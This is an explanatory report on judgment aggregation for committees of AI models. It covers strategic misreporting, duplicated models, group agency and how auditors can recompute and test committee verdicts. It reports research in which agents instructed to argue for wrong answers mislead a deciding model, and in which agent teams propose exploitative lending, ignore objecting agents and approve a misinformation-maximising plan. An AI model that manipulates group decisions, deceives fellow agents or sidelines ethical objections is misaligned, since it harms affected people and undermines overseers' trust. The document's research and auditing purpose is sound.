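Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A member has an opportunity if the group disagrees with them about a proposition and they could make the group's judgment match their own by misreporting their judgment on that proposition or another. Whether the member also has an incentive depends on what they want.

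Judge 2's false vote produces the verdict that judge 2 thinks is right, but it also makes the court find that the contract was invalid, which judge 2 believes is false. An *outcome-oriented* judge cares only about the verdict, so voting falsely is worthwhile. A *reason-oriented* judge cares only about the findings on the premises, perhaps because they will bind later courts, and so has no reason to vote falsely under the premise-based procedure.

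An outcome-oriented judge can choose the best strategy without knowing how the others will vote. For an opponent of liability, rejecting both premises never leads to a worse verdict than voting honestly, and sometimes leads to a better one. A supporter of liability does best to accept both. If everyone votes this way, each premise gets as many votes as liability would get in a direct vote, so the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures produce the same verdict. Dietrich and List prove this for any number of premises.

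In the contract case, judges 2 and 3 would both reject every proposition, and the court would announce that there was no contract and no breach, although two of the three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach. The premise-based procedure would also lose any advantage in accuracy over the conclusion-based one.

One dishonest judge has limited power. If most judges honestly accept liability, they also accept both premises and outvote the dissenter on each. A dishonest judge can therefore overturn a finding of liability only in a dilemma, and only if one of the premises passed by a single vote.

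### Why good rules leave opportunities

According to Dietrich and List's 2007 paper, a rule that accepts every profile gives members no opportunity to manipulate if and only if it is independent and monotonic. An independent rule decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition, and under a monotonic rule, extra support for a proposition never makes the group drop it. Conclusion-based voting qualifies, but it leaves the premises undecided. Requiring unanimity for positive findings also qualifies, and it keeps the court's judgments complete and consistent. If the judges also vote on the legal doctrine, the only qualifying rules that give complete and consistent judgments and let the votes affect every open question are dictatorships.

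Dietrich and List extend this analysis to numerical estimates in their 2026 paper. A member can manipulate the group's estimate if a false report would move it towards the member's own. Suppose three models estimate a cost at 10, 12 and 20, so the average is 14. The third model can raise the average to 20, its true estimate, by reporting 38. The median is 12, and no report from the third model can raise it.

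By their Theorem 2, a rule that accepts every consistent profile is non-manipulable only if it satisfies both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Without independence, a member can sometimes influence one answer by misreporting another, as judge 2 does. Without reinforcement monotonicity, a member can sometimes influence an answer by misreporting their view on that issue, as the third model does with the average.

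Of the six conditions in their impossibility theorem, these two seemed the easiest to give up, but a rule that gives up either one can be manipulated. It follows directly that, on problems that link three or more issues in the way the economists' forecasts do, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality (Theorem 3).

Suppose the economists take medians only of productivity and employment and multiply the two medians, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. Expert 2 expects 3,393 billion. By falsely reporting a productivity of 116 thousand euros or more, expert 2 can raise the median productivity from 106 to 116 thousand and the implied GDP to 3,016 billion. This brings the group's GDP figure closer to what expert 2 really expects, but moves its productivity figure further away.

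### Who controls the agenda of an AI committee

Whoever writes the prompts for an AI committee decides which questions it answers, in what order and in what words. Whoever splits the task decides what counts as a premise, and whoever picks the models influences the profile of judgments. In a system with an orchestrator, a model makes some of these choices anew for each case.

The people who set the agenda can skew the result without wanting a particular outcome. An engineer might write a lending rubric with four questions about income and one about credit history because income is easier to describe. If the committee then uses the distance-based rule, and the four income questions amount to the same question, disagreement about income counts four times as much as disagreement about credit history, which an auditor looking only for bad intentions would miss.

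Dietrich assumes that members keep the same judgments whatever the agenda, and notes that other forms of manipulation become possible if they don't. Language models often violate this assumption. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research by Yang and colleagues, who found that models' votes depended on the voting method, the order of presentation and the persona in the prompt.

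### Copies as extra votes

The case for anonymity assumes that each vote comes from a separate person. A rule that treats all runs alike counts another run of the same model as a new member. Suppose three models judge a yes-or-no question independently. Model A is right with probability 0.7, and models B and C are each right with probability 0.8. With one vote each, the majority is right 86.4 per cent of the time. If someone adds two copies of model A that always agree with it, A's judgment determines three of the five votes, and the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

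The larger committee is a dictatorship in practice, even though its rule satisfies anonymity. Its findings are consistent whenever model A's are, so a check for contradictions would not reveal the problem. Taking the median does not help either, because if three of the five estimates are identical to A's, the median is too.

An ensemble can end up with several copies of one model without anyone intending it. A designer may run the cheapest model most often to save money, or include several products without realising that they use the same underlying model.

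### Whether language models vote strategically

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether language models find and cast false ballots that improve the result for them. Each test case gives a model a preference ranking, the other voters' ballots and one of five voting rules. A program works out the result of every ballot the model could cast, which shows whether a false ballot would help and whether the model found the best one. The program also counts false ballots that gain nothing. They plan to use 600 elections, four models and four kinds of prompt, including one that encourages sincerity and one that encourages strategy.

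The paper reports only baselines computed by the program, not results for any language model, and notes that no peer-reviewed work gives such results for this task. It also describes a study by Holliday and colleagues, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The networks learned fairly easily to manipulate Borda voting, which gives candidates points according to their rank, but had more difficulty with instant-runoff voting. This shows that some artificial systems can learn to vote strategically when trained to, but the study gives little evidence on whether a chatbot does so unprompted.

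Even a good score on the test would not show how a committee of models behaves on connected questions. A model that can find an advantageous false ballot can manipulate the vote, but it may have no stake in the verdict. A designer might accidentally give it a stake, for instance by telling it to represent a customer and then asking it to judge the customer's claim.

A model could also cast the same votes as an outcome-oriented judge without voting strategically. If it reaches a verdict first and then adjusts its findings on the premises to match, it will accept both premises when the verdict is liable and reject both when the verdict is not liable. Premise-based voting would then be no more accurate than voting on the verdict. To test for this, a designer can ask some runs about the premises without mentioning liability and compare their answers with those of runs told that the premises determine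 liability.

### Members that argue for a wrong answer

Non-manipulability assumes that members want the group to agree with their own judgments. Dietrich and List's 2007 paper gives a counterexample in which the owner of an oil company believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but wants a committee to deny it to avoid a tax. An AI agent instructed to defend a false answer is in a similar position, so a non-manipulable rule gives no guarantee against it.

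Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured the influence of such agents. One model made the final decision after reading answers and reasons from five others. The researchers varied how many of the five, from none to all, were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Each question had one correct answer, and the topics were social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools.

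With five honest advisers, the deciding model generally did as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models coped with one or two dishonest advisers, but accuracy collapsed once there were three. With five dishonest advisers, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 per cent. More capable dishonest advisers did more damage, and even a single dishonest adviser usually had more influence when it made longer arguments. A reasoning model in the deciding role was also vulnerable.

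In the main test of group size, all six agents used the same type of model, so the results are also some evidence about the influence of copies. The results come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from a committee in which one model makes the decision. Ko and colleagues did not test a plain majority vote.

Simple arithmetic shows what such a vote would do on a yes-or-no question if each honest member is right with probability 0.8, independently, and the dishonest ones always give the wrong answer:

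| Dishonest members out of five | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 0% |

A vote therefore limits the effect of long arguments but not the effect of numbers, and a dishonest minority can still do serious harm.

A dishonest member has several chances to change the verdict when there are several premises. Suppose the same five members vote separately on two security checks and approve software only if a majority finds that it passes each one. One member determined to block approval lowers the chance that sound software is approved from 89 to 67 per cent. A member determined to approve everything raises the chance of approving software that fails one of the checks from about 5 to 18 per cent.

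### Remedies and their costs

A designer can fix the questions, their wording and the voting rule before any model answers, and keep them the same for every case. This stops anyone from adjusting the agenda after seeing how the models tend to answer. It does not correct a bad initial choice, and it makes adding a question harder when a case raises an issue nobody foresaw. List warns that members can still have an incentive to vote falsely when the order of the questions is fixed.

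Choosing the order at random prevents the chair from picking the verdict, but it leaves the verdict to chance. In the contract case, the court finds the defendant liable only if it decides liability last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Two customers with identical claims could therefore get different verdicts. Randomising the order in which each run answers the questions is safer. This spreads the effects of prompt order across the runs, and the designer can still combine their answers by a fixed rule.

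Median rules prevent members from pulling a single estimate towards their own by exaggerating, but they can produce contradictions on connected questions. According to the 2026 paper, these contradictions can't arise when, for any two members, one gives a figure at least as high as the other's on every issue. One member then has the median figure on every issue, as under unidimensional alignment. The economists don't fit this pattern, because expert 2 has the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment. A designer can also avoid contradictions by taking medians only on the premises, but members can still manipulate the figures that the group derives from those medians.

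To limit the influence of copies, a designer can give each model one vote, however many times it runs. This requires knowing which products share a model, and different models may still make the same mistakes. To keep the benefit of repeated runs, the designer can let the majority of a model's runs decide its vote, but the result can then differ from a majority vote across all runs. If two models each favour liability by three runs to two and a third opposes it by five to none, the models favour liability by two to one, although only six of the 15 runs do. The majority judgments of a single model's runs on connected questions can also contradict one another, so the designer needs a rule that guarantees each model's judgments are consistent before the models vote.

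Designers who worry about outcome-oriented members can have each member judge one premise without telling it how its answer will be used. Keeping the other members' votes secret isn't enough, because an outcome-oriented member can vote falsely without knowing them. Hiding the purpose works only if the member can't guess it from the question, and a member asked "Was there a valid contract?" could probably guess that the question is part of a lawsuit.

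## When a group holds attitudes that its members do not

When judges vote against their beliefs, a court can find that there was no contract even though most of its judges believe there was one. A court's findings can also differ from its judges' beliefs when they vote honestly. List and Pettit conclude that some organised groups have beliefs of their own that nobody can infer from the members' beliefs about the same question. If they are right, an AI committee might believe things that none of its models believes.

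### The argument from consistency

List and Pettit's argument has three steps:

1. A group that acts on its judgments needs them to be consistent, and to settle the questions it faces, whatever its members happen to think.
2. Majority voting on each proposition cannot guarantee this, and the impossibility theorems extend the problem to almost every rule that decides each proposition separately.
3. So the group's attitude to a proposition cannot, in general, depend only on the members' attitudes to that same proposition.

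Philosophers express the conclusion in terms of *supervenience*. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because two screens cannot show different pictures unless at least one pixel differs. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, distinguishes two ways in which a group's attitudes might supervene on its members':

- *Proposition-wise supervenience*: the group's attitude to a proposition cannot differ unless some member's attitude to that same proposition differs.
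- *Holistic supervenience*: the group's attitude to a proposition cannot differ unless the members differ in their attitudes somewhere across the connected propositions, or in something else they contribute.

Both definitions assume a fixed aggregation rule, since changing the rule can change the result even if the members' attitudes stay the same. Proposition-wise supervenience is the same as the independence condition in the impossibility theorems.

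Two cases show that it fails under premise-based voting. Each cell gives the answers on the contract, the breach and liability, in that order.

| | Original case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Judge 2 | yes, no, no | no, no, no |
| Judge 3 | no, yes, no | no, no, no |
| Court | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no |

In both cases, judge 1 accepts liability and judges 2 and 3 reject it. Yet the court finds the defendant liable only in the original case. Holistic supervenience still holds because the court derives its verdict from the votes on the contract and the breach, so the verdict cannot change unless a judge changes one of those votes.

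With three premises, the group can even accept a conclusion that every member rejects, as with the employees' pay sacrifice. For example, three models might judge whether a software library is safe, which requires it to pass three checks. If each model thinks the library fails a different check, each would call it unsafe, but the panel finds it safe. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, cites an example of Pettit's with the same structure. If all three models instead thought the library failed every check, both the models and the panel would call it unsafe. So even when the members all agree on a conclusion, their agreement doesn't determine the group's view of it.

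The third step needs the words "in general" because there are exceptions. A dictatorship satisfies proposition-wise supervenience, and so, on the court's agenda, does the rule that requires unanimity for every positive finding. Majority voting also gives consistent judgments when the members can be ordered so that the group adopts the median member's view. List and Pettit's claim concerns groups that want to use all their members' judgments, cannot count on such an ordering, and face questions connected closely enough for the theorems to apply.

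### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

People mean different things when they say that a group believes something. List separates three of them.

An *aggregate attitude* is a summary of the members' attitudes, such as the majority view in an opinion poll. In 1975, the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that all talk of group attitudes is of this kind. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. An observer can produce such a summary for people who have never met, and can also infer one from behaviour. For example, if a bet that pays one dollar when a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, the observer can read the price as the market's probability of 0.6 that the candidate will win.

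A *common attitude* is one that every member of a group holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. Paper money works because of common beliefs, but these can be hard to establish. If two generals can coordinate an attack only through a messenger who may be captured, they never reach a common belief about the plan, because whoever sent the last message cannot know whether it arrived. People can also act as if they shared an attitude that none of them holds, as when everyone in a country privately hates its government but thinks the others support it.

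A *corporate attitude* belongs to the group as an agent and guides what the group does. Companies, courts and states can have such attitudes, but the people who happen to be in Times Square cannot. Most members may never have considered the question, as when a state acts on a belief that its intelligence service formed.

| | Aggregate | Common | Corporate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on | Members' attitudes to the same proposition | Those attitudes, and beliefs about one another's attitudes | Attitudes to many connected propositions, and other contributions |
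| Consistent? | Not necessarily | Yes, if each member is | Mostly, or the group is not an agent |
| Possible example in an AI committee | The majority answer of 41 runs | A fact that every debating agent has read and knows the others have read | A finding on which the committee's later decisions rely |

List doubts that the result of a premise-based vote is an aggregate attitude, because it can differ so much from what the members think. He suggests that such rules produce *potential* corporate attitudes, which a group might rationally endorse if it were an agent. The examples of the court and the software panel therefore show what a group's attitudes must be like if it is an agent and wants to be consistent, but they don't show that either group is an agent.

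### Why treat a group as an agent?

The case for real group agents comes from the social sciences. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by ascribing beliefs and goals to them. He argues that if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. Joint action isn't sufficient for group agency. When workers go on strike together, we can explain the strike by what each of them wants, without positing a further agent.

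This approach relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for agency. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. If that assumption reliably predicts its behaviour, it counts as an agent. For example, a player can predict a chess computer's moves better by asking which move would win than by studying its circuits. Group agents are supposed to pass the same test.

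According to *The normative standing of group agents* (2012), List and Pettit hold that groups literally have attitudes that cannot be analysed in terms of their members' attitudes. They also hold that good explanations should not posit forces above individual attitudes and behaviour. Holistic supervenience allows them to hold both views. Spiegel (2026) notes that they support their view with conceptual and logical arguments, whereas the psychologist Michael Tomasello used experiments to study how people come to share intentions.

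### Are the members and the rule enough?

A sceptic can accept all the examples and still see no need for a group mind. Anyone who knows the judges' votes and the voting rule can work out the verdict, so it seems redundant to say that the court has a belief of its own. List and Pettit reply that two groups whose members hold identical attitudes can form different views, as when one court uses a premise-based procedure and another a conclusion-based one. This shows that the members' attitudes alone don't determine the group's view, but the sceptic's explanation already included the voting rule.

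A better reply appeals to what we want to explain. Under premise-based voting, 16 of the 64 possible profiles lead the court to find the defendant liable. Someone predicting whether the court will award damages needs to know the finding, not which of the 16 profiles produced it. List compares this with the view that mental states depend on the brain but do not reduce to it. The comparison shows that group-level explanations are useful, but whether they are indispensable depends on how hard it would be to do without them. No one could realistically trace a state's foreign policy to the attitudes of millions of citizens, but a program can quickly trace a committee's verdict to 41 logged runs.

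Moen's objection instead rests on strategic voting. A discursive dilemma requires members to vote sincerely. If judges 2 and 3 care only about the verdict and vote accordingly, the dilemma disappears and the court needs no rule for resolving contradictions. Moen argues that the members' preferences then determine the result, whether the procedure is premise-based, conclusion-based or distance-based. The court rejects the conclusion if its members care about the conclusion, and accepts both the premises and the conclusion if they care about the premises.

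The claim about members who care about the premises is doubtful, because under the conclusion-based procedure judge 2 would have to vote for liability, which would commit the court to finding a breach that judge 2 believes never happened. The claim about members who care about the conclusion is sound, so the voting rule can make no difference, even though it was supposed to give the group its independence.

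In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen adds that strategic votes can give a group beliefs that no sensible agent would form. In his example, all three members of a party believe that emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose climate policies and vote against this claim to make sure the policies fail, so the party denies what all its members believe. Those two could have defeated the policies by voting honestly, because they also outvote the third member on whether warming would justify the policies.

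A variant of the contract case avoids this weakness. Suppose liability also requires that the customer suffered a loss, and all three judges believe that she did. If judges 2 and 3 reject every premise to prevent a finding of liability, the court finds that there was no loss, which no judge believes. Someone who took the intentional stance towards the court and looked at the evidence would have predicted that it would find a loss.

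List and Pettit say a group can remedy this either by choosing procedures that give its members no reason to misreport, or by encouraging them to care about the reasons for a decision, for instance by holding honest members in esteem. Moen replies that suitable procedures are seldom available, and that relying on members' virtue makes group agency an ideal, whereas List and Pettit wanted a theory that fits real people. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Moen again argues that analysing how individuals interact undermines the case for real group agents.

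Moen shows that explaining how a group came to hold a strange belief often requires looking at its members. But the belief may still predict what the group does next. For example, a court that has found no loss will award no damages, whatever its judges privately think.

His objection also has less force against committees of models, which often have no stake in the verdict. A case that he treats as very special is more relevant to them. When specialists each judge one premise, as in many AI pipelines, the group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects, even if everyone votes sincerely.

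### Can a formula produce a belief?

It seems odd to say that anything has formed a belief when a line of code derives "liable" from two vote counts. Moen distinguishes a group that only ends up with consistent attitudes from one that controls how it forms them, and argues that List and Pettit's account requires the second kind. Pettit prefers groups whose members learn that their votes conflict, discuss the conflict and vote again. Moen replies that bargaining among the members explains the result of such a discussion. Defenders of group agency therefore have trouble attributing the resolution to the group, since it seems to be the members' own if they work it out and to involve no thought by anyone if a formula produces it.

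The usual answer comes from *functionalism*, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. On this theory, a belief is a state that represents how things are and guides the agent's actions. A committee can therefore have beliefs even if no step in its procedure thinks, just as a person can have beliefs even if no single neuron thinks. List grants that even a thermostat might count as a trivial agent. But an output such as "liable" is a belief only if it goes on to guide what the group does.

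### The 2012 exchange

List and Pettit (2012), in *Episteme symposium on group agency*, replied to Gaus, Cariani, Sylvan and Briggs, four critics of their book. Gaus had criticised the standards of rationality that they set for groups. List later explained that groups need not be more rational than people, who are agents even though they misjudge probabilities and change their minds when someone rewords a question. In his view, only pervasive irrationality rules out agency. He considers a stampeding crowd to be no agent at all, rather than an irrational one. But he puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a group is an agent, whereas we presume that a human being is one.

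This makes the standard easier to meet, but it weakens the first step of the argument from consistency. If a group may sometimes contradict itself, a court that decides every proposition by majority vote might qualify as an agent, and its attitude to each proposition would supervene on its members' attitudes to that proposition alone. The argument is more persuasive for groups that would contradict themselves often, such as a large committee of only moderately accurate runs.

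Another criticism in the exchange was that a group's belief may depend on attitudes of its members that are weaker than belief, such as acceptance. A judge who thinks the defendant is not liable can still accept liability as the court's position and sign the judgment. If the court believes whatever enough of its judges accept in this sense, its attitude to liability depends on their attitudes to liability after all.

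One can answer that the judges sign because the procedure has already produced the verdict, so their acceptance doesn't determine it. But their acceptance may still make the verdict the court's own position and not just the result of a count. In many AI committees, the models never see the verdict, so they cannot accept it even in this weak sense.

### When an AI committee holds an attitude

List compares organised groups to AI systems because both can be non-human agents that pursue goals, and he suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. His examples are mostly single systems, such as driverless cars and trading programs. He notes that research on multi-agent systems typically focuses more on how the agents interact than on whether the system as a whole becomes an agent.

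On his definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals. Together with the demand for some rationality, this suggests four conditions under which a committee holds an attitude and does not merely print a verdict:

- It *keeps* the verdict, so that the verdict is still available when related questions arise.
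- It *reasons from* the verdict, using it as a premise in later decisions.
- It *acts on* the verdict in pursuit of some goal.
- It *repairs conflicts*, by revising something when the verdict clashes with other findings or new evidence.

Suppose 41 runs vote once on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, a program prints "liable", and the process ends. The committee keeps nothing, so it has no later decisions to reason about and no action to take. A manager who reads the verdict and pays the customer acts on his or her own belief about the case, as a politician might after reading an opinion poll. A premise-based rule makes the printed findings consistent, but consistency alone does not make them anyone's belief.

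Suppose the three models that judged the software library work for a company as a permanent panel whose goal is to keep unsafe programs from being released. In January, they vote on the three checks, and the panel records the library as safe in a shared register. In March, a program that uses the library comes up for review. The panel's code reads in the register that the library is safe, and releases the program after it passes its other checks. In May, a report shows that the library leaks data. The panel reopens the January finding, reverses it, and reviews every program it approved on that basis.

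This panel meets all four conditions. From January to May it treats the library as safe, although each of its models would call the library unsafe if asked. Someone predicting in April whether the panel will approve another program that uses the library would do better to consult the register than to ask the models. The group's attitude gives the right prediction where the members' attitudes to the same proposition would give the wrong one, and Dennett's test depends on this kind of predictive success. A sceptic could also predict the approval from the January votes and the code, but only by reconstructing the entry in the register.

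Small changes to the design would alter this conclusion. If no later review consulted the register, it would be only an archive. If an employee had to notice the report in May and correct the entry, the group that holds and corrects the belief would include the employee. If the models read the register before each review and came to agree with it, the panel might still believe that the library is safe, but its members would believe it too. If the panel had used majority voting on every proposition, the register would list the library both as having passed every check and as unsafe, so the decision in March would depend on which entry the code read.

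A synthesiser's answer often reads like one person's considered view, with reasons, reservations and a conclusion. This is weak evidence that the committee has a view, because a model can write this way about any set of reports. A synthesiser that runs once and retains no information afterwards fails the same conditions as the one-off vote, even if it resolves a contradiction.

A committee with a synthesiser may not even satisfy holistic supervenience. The synthesiser can give different answers from the same reports, so the committee's answer can change while the members' judgments stay the same. One can restore supervenience by counting the synthesiser as a member and its random choices as part of its contribution. But the more the answer depends on the synthesiser, the more it looks like one model's opinion. Moen observes that a group under a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because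 its attitudes reduce to the dictator's.

The same doubt applies when a lead agent remembers its conclusions, acts on them and sends other agents for information. The committee may well meet the four conditions for holding attitudes, but those attitudes could be the lead agent's, with the other agents serving as its sources. They are more plausibly the committee's if the other agents' findings can bind the lead agent even when it disagrees.

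### Whether the members have attitudes

So far this report has treated the models as members with judgments of their own. The theorems require only yes-or-no answers that are logically related, so they apply whether or not the models believe their answers. List's definition of an agent does not require consciousness or a biological body, and he allows that a sufficiently sophisticated robot could qualify.

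A single run that answers three questions and stops does poorly on the four conditions. It can reason from its answer on the contract to its answer on liability, but it doesn't retain or act on either answer. An agent that works for hours with tools and notes does better. A standing panel could thus hold beliefs even if the runs that supply its votes have none, just as a person has beliefs although neurons do not. Holistic supervenience permits this because members can contribute something other than attitudes. The claim that the group believes what its members do not would then be true but much less surprising, since the members would have no beliefs.

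One could instead ascribe beliefs to the model and treat each run as a sample of what the model is inclined to answer. But runs that are each consistent can produce majority answers that contradict each other, so if the model believes whatever it answers most often, it may believe that there was a valid contract and a breach but no liability. The discursive dilemma then arises again within a single model, and anyone who ascribes beliefs to the model has to choose an aggregation rule first. Treating the share of consistent runs that give an answer as the model's degree of belief in it avoids the contradiction, as averaging did for the judges.

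## What an audit of an AI committee has to examine

An auditor who questions the members of a committee one at a time can learn every member's view of a proposition without learning the committee's. All three models on the software panel would have said, if asked, that the library was not safe, yet the panel treated it as safe until May. The auditor also needs the members' answers to the connected questions and the rule that combines them.

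Suppose a platform removes a post if and only if it identifies a private person and encourages others to harass that person. Three models judge every post, the committee takes the majority view on each criterion, and a program derives the decision. Their answers on one post are:

| | Identifies a private person | Encourages harassment | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
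| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes |

If the auditor asks only whether to remove the post, two of the three models answer no, but the committee removes it.

### What the records allow

An auditor who knows the aggregation rule can use a program to recompute the verdict from each model's answers, if the platform has stored them. If the result differs from the recorded verdict, the code has a fault, someone changed the record, or someone overrode the committee. This check works even after the platform has retired the models, but it can't show whether their answers were right.

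An auditor who knows the rule but has no record of the members' answers on each criterion can only sometimes work out the verdict from their views on removal. If two or three models would remove the post, the committee must remove it, because those models accept both criteria. If none would, the committee must keep it. If exactly one would, either verdict is possible. This uncertain range is much wider in a larger committee. With 41 runs, either verdict is possible when 1 to 20 of them would remove the post. Even if only one would, the other 40 could split evenly between the two criteria, giving each criterion 21 votes.

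The auditor can narrow this down by rerunning the models on the same post many times and calculating how often the committee would remove it. This gives a probability of removal rather than the original verdict, and it assumes that nobody has updated the models since.

If a synthesiser produces the verdict, an auditor cannot recompute it even from a complete record of the members' reports, because nobody has written down the rule for combining them. The auditor therefore has to test the synthesiser.

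### Four tests

The auditor can start by asking each model all three questions in a single prompt, and asking the committee the same questions. Comparing the judgment sets shows which models give inconsistent answers and on which questions the committee departs from the majority. It also shows whether the committee returns any judgment on the criteria, since some committees return only a verdict. But the models' answers may differ from those they gave when the platform made its decision.

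Next, the auditor replays stored profiles. For a rule written in code, one replay per profile is enough. A synthesiser needs many, because it may give different verdicts on the same reports. Even after 20 identical verdicts in a row, the true rate of the other verdict could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 identical verdicts. A replay takes the members' answers as given, so it cannot detect mistakes in them.

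The third test is to change one member's answers at a time and see whether the verdict changes. In the example, all three models are decisive. Model B's own conclusion is to keep the post, but the committee would have kept it if B had also answered no to whether the post identifies a private person. An auditor who looked only at the models' conclusions about removal would hold model A alone responsible.

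This test identifies no model as decisive when all three make the same mistake, because the other two still outvote whichever one the auditor changes. The auditor has to change two or more members together to find such cases. In a debate, changing one agent's first answer can also change what the others conclude, so the auditor has to rerun the whole debate.

Finally, the auditor changes the order of the questions and, for a synthesiser, the order of the reports. If the verdict changes consistently with the order, rather than just varying between replays, whoever sets the order has some control over the outcome. The test doesn't show which order gives the right verdict, and it doesn't cover other irrelevant changes, such as wording. Sheshanarayana and Magar phrased each request in four ways, for example by adding urgency or an appeal to authority. On average, single agents gave the same decision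 on all four versions in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 73 per cent for committees of specialists.

### How many profiles to test

With k independent criteria, each member has 2ᵏ consistent judgment sets, so n members can form 2ᵏⁿ profiles. If the rule treats members equally, only the number of members holding each judgment set matters, so there are far fewer cases to check.

| Members | Criteria | Profiles | Cases if members count equally |
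|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 64 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 32,768 | 5,984 |
| 5 | 5 | 33.6 million | 376,992 |
| 41 | 2 | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 13,244 |

The auditor of a synthesiser cannot use the smaller figures, because they assume equal treatment, which is one of the things to test. A full test is still feasible for three members and two criteria. Running all 64 profiles 20 times with the reports in each of six orders takes 7,680 runs. For five members and five criteria, the auditor has to test a sample of profiles.

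A random sample would be a poor choice because only six of the 64 profiles, the discursive dilemmas, can show whether a synthesiser follows the votes on the criteria or the votes on removal. These may be rare in real cases, but the auditor can write artificial reports that produce them.

The third test also helps to identify the rule. If the auditor tries it on all 64 profiles, each rule leaves a different pattern in how often a change to one model's answers can alter the verdict:

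| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each criterion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Majority on removal | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Remove only if all three would | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Adopt model A's answers | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A synthesiser may match none of these rows. Because it also reads the prose in the reports, it can reach different verdicts on two sets of reports with the same yes-or-no answers. The auditor can therefore estimate its usual verdict on a profile, but cannot prove that the verdict will always be the same.

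In Sheshanarayana and Magar's experiment, models given the same instructions for combining three specialists' advice behaved as if they were applying different rules. Qwen-2.5-7B followed a lone recommendation to refuse a request in 90 per cent of cases. Llama-3.2-3B followed a lone recommendation to comply in 81 per cent of cases, but followed none of the 101 lone recommendations to refer the request upwards. Each model also generated its own specialists' advice, so the models did not receive identical reports, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. A platform that replaces its synthesiser with a newer model should therefore assume that the rule has changed and repeat the audit.

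They also removed one specialist at a time. With Phi-4, leaving out the specialist on oversight cut needless referrals from 42 to 23 per cent and raised accuracy from 60 to 67 per cent. Leaving out the specialist on hidden harm did not reduce needless referrals. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Teams of agents compared with single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as well as the model it is built from. They gave single agents and teams the same twelve tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client who could profit from the kind of conduct that US agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which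 hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

A model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric based on the published constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. The researchers scored the software by running it. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Some of that gap came from refusals, which earned full marks, but without them it was still 2.27 points. Human raters assessed 74 of the proposals and also found the teams' work less ethical, giving teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

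Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that in the lending task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers, while the team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that encouraged repeated refinancing.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. When agents raised objections, others ignored their emails and sometimes left them off later ones. In one software run, an agent wrote a balanced ranking method but then approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. An auditor who examined only the first agent's method would have found nothing wrong.

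The gap varied between models. With Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent. These models all date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The study still shows that good results from a single agent don't guarantee good results from a team.

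It shows much less about aggregation. The agents had no fixed agenda and did not vote, and in the consultancy one agent wrote the final proposal. The team may have done worse because dividing the work changed what each agent judged (a change in the profile), or because the final writer gave objections too little weight (a feature of the aggregation rule). Researchers could separate these explanations by asking every agent the same questions about the plan, such as whether it exploits poor borrowers, and comparing the answers with the final proposal. They could then take a majority vote on those answers and see whether the result was more ethical.

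*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about large populations of interacting agents, where the cause is social influence rather than the division of labour.

### Whether testing the verdicts is enough

An auditor could skip this detail, give the committee a few thousand posts with known answers, and count its mistakes. This directly measures what the platform cares about, which is whether the committee removes the right posts. It works for any rule and would have detected the problem in Anthropic's teams. It may well be enough where cases are plentiful and similar and nobody needs an explanation.

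Testing only the verdicts is not enough if the platform has to give reasons, because the committee, like the court, can reach the right verdict while being wrong about one of the criteria. Such a test would count these cases as successes, even though the platform would be giving users false explanations.

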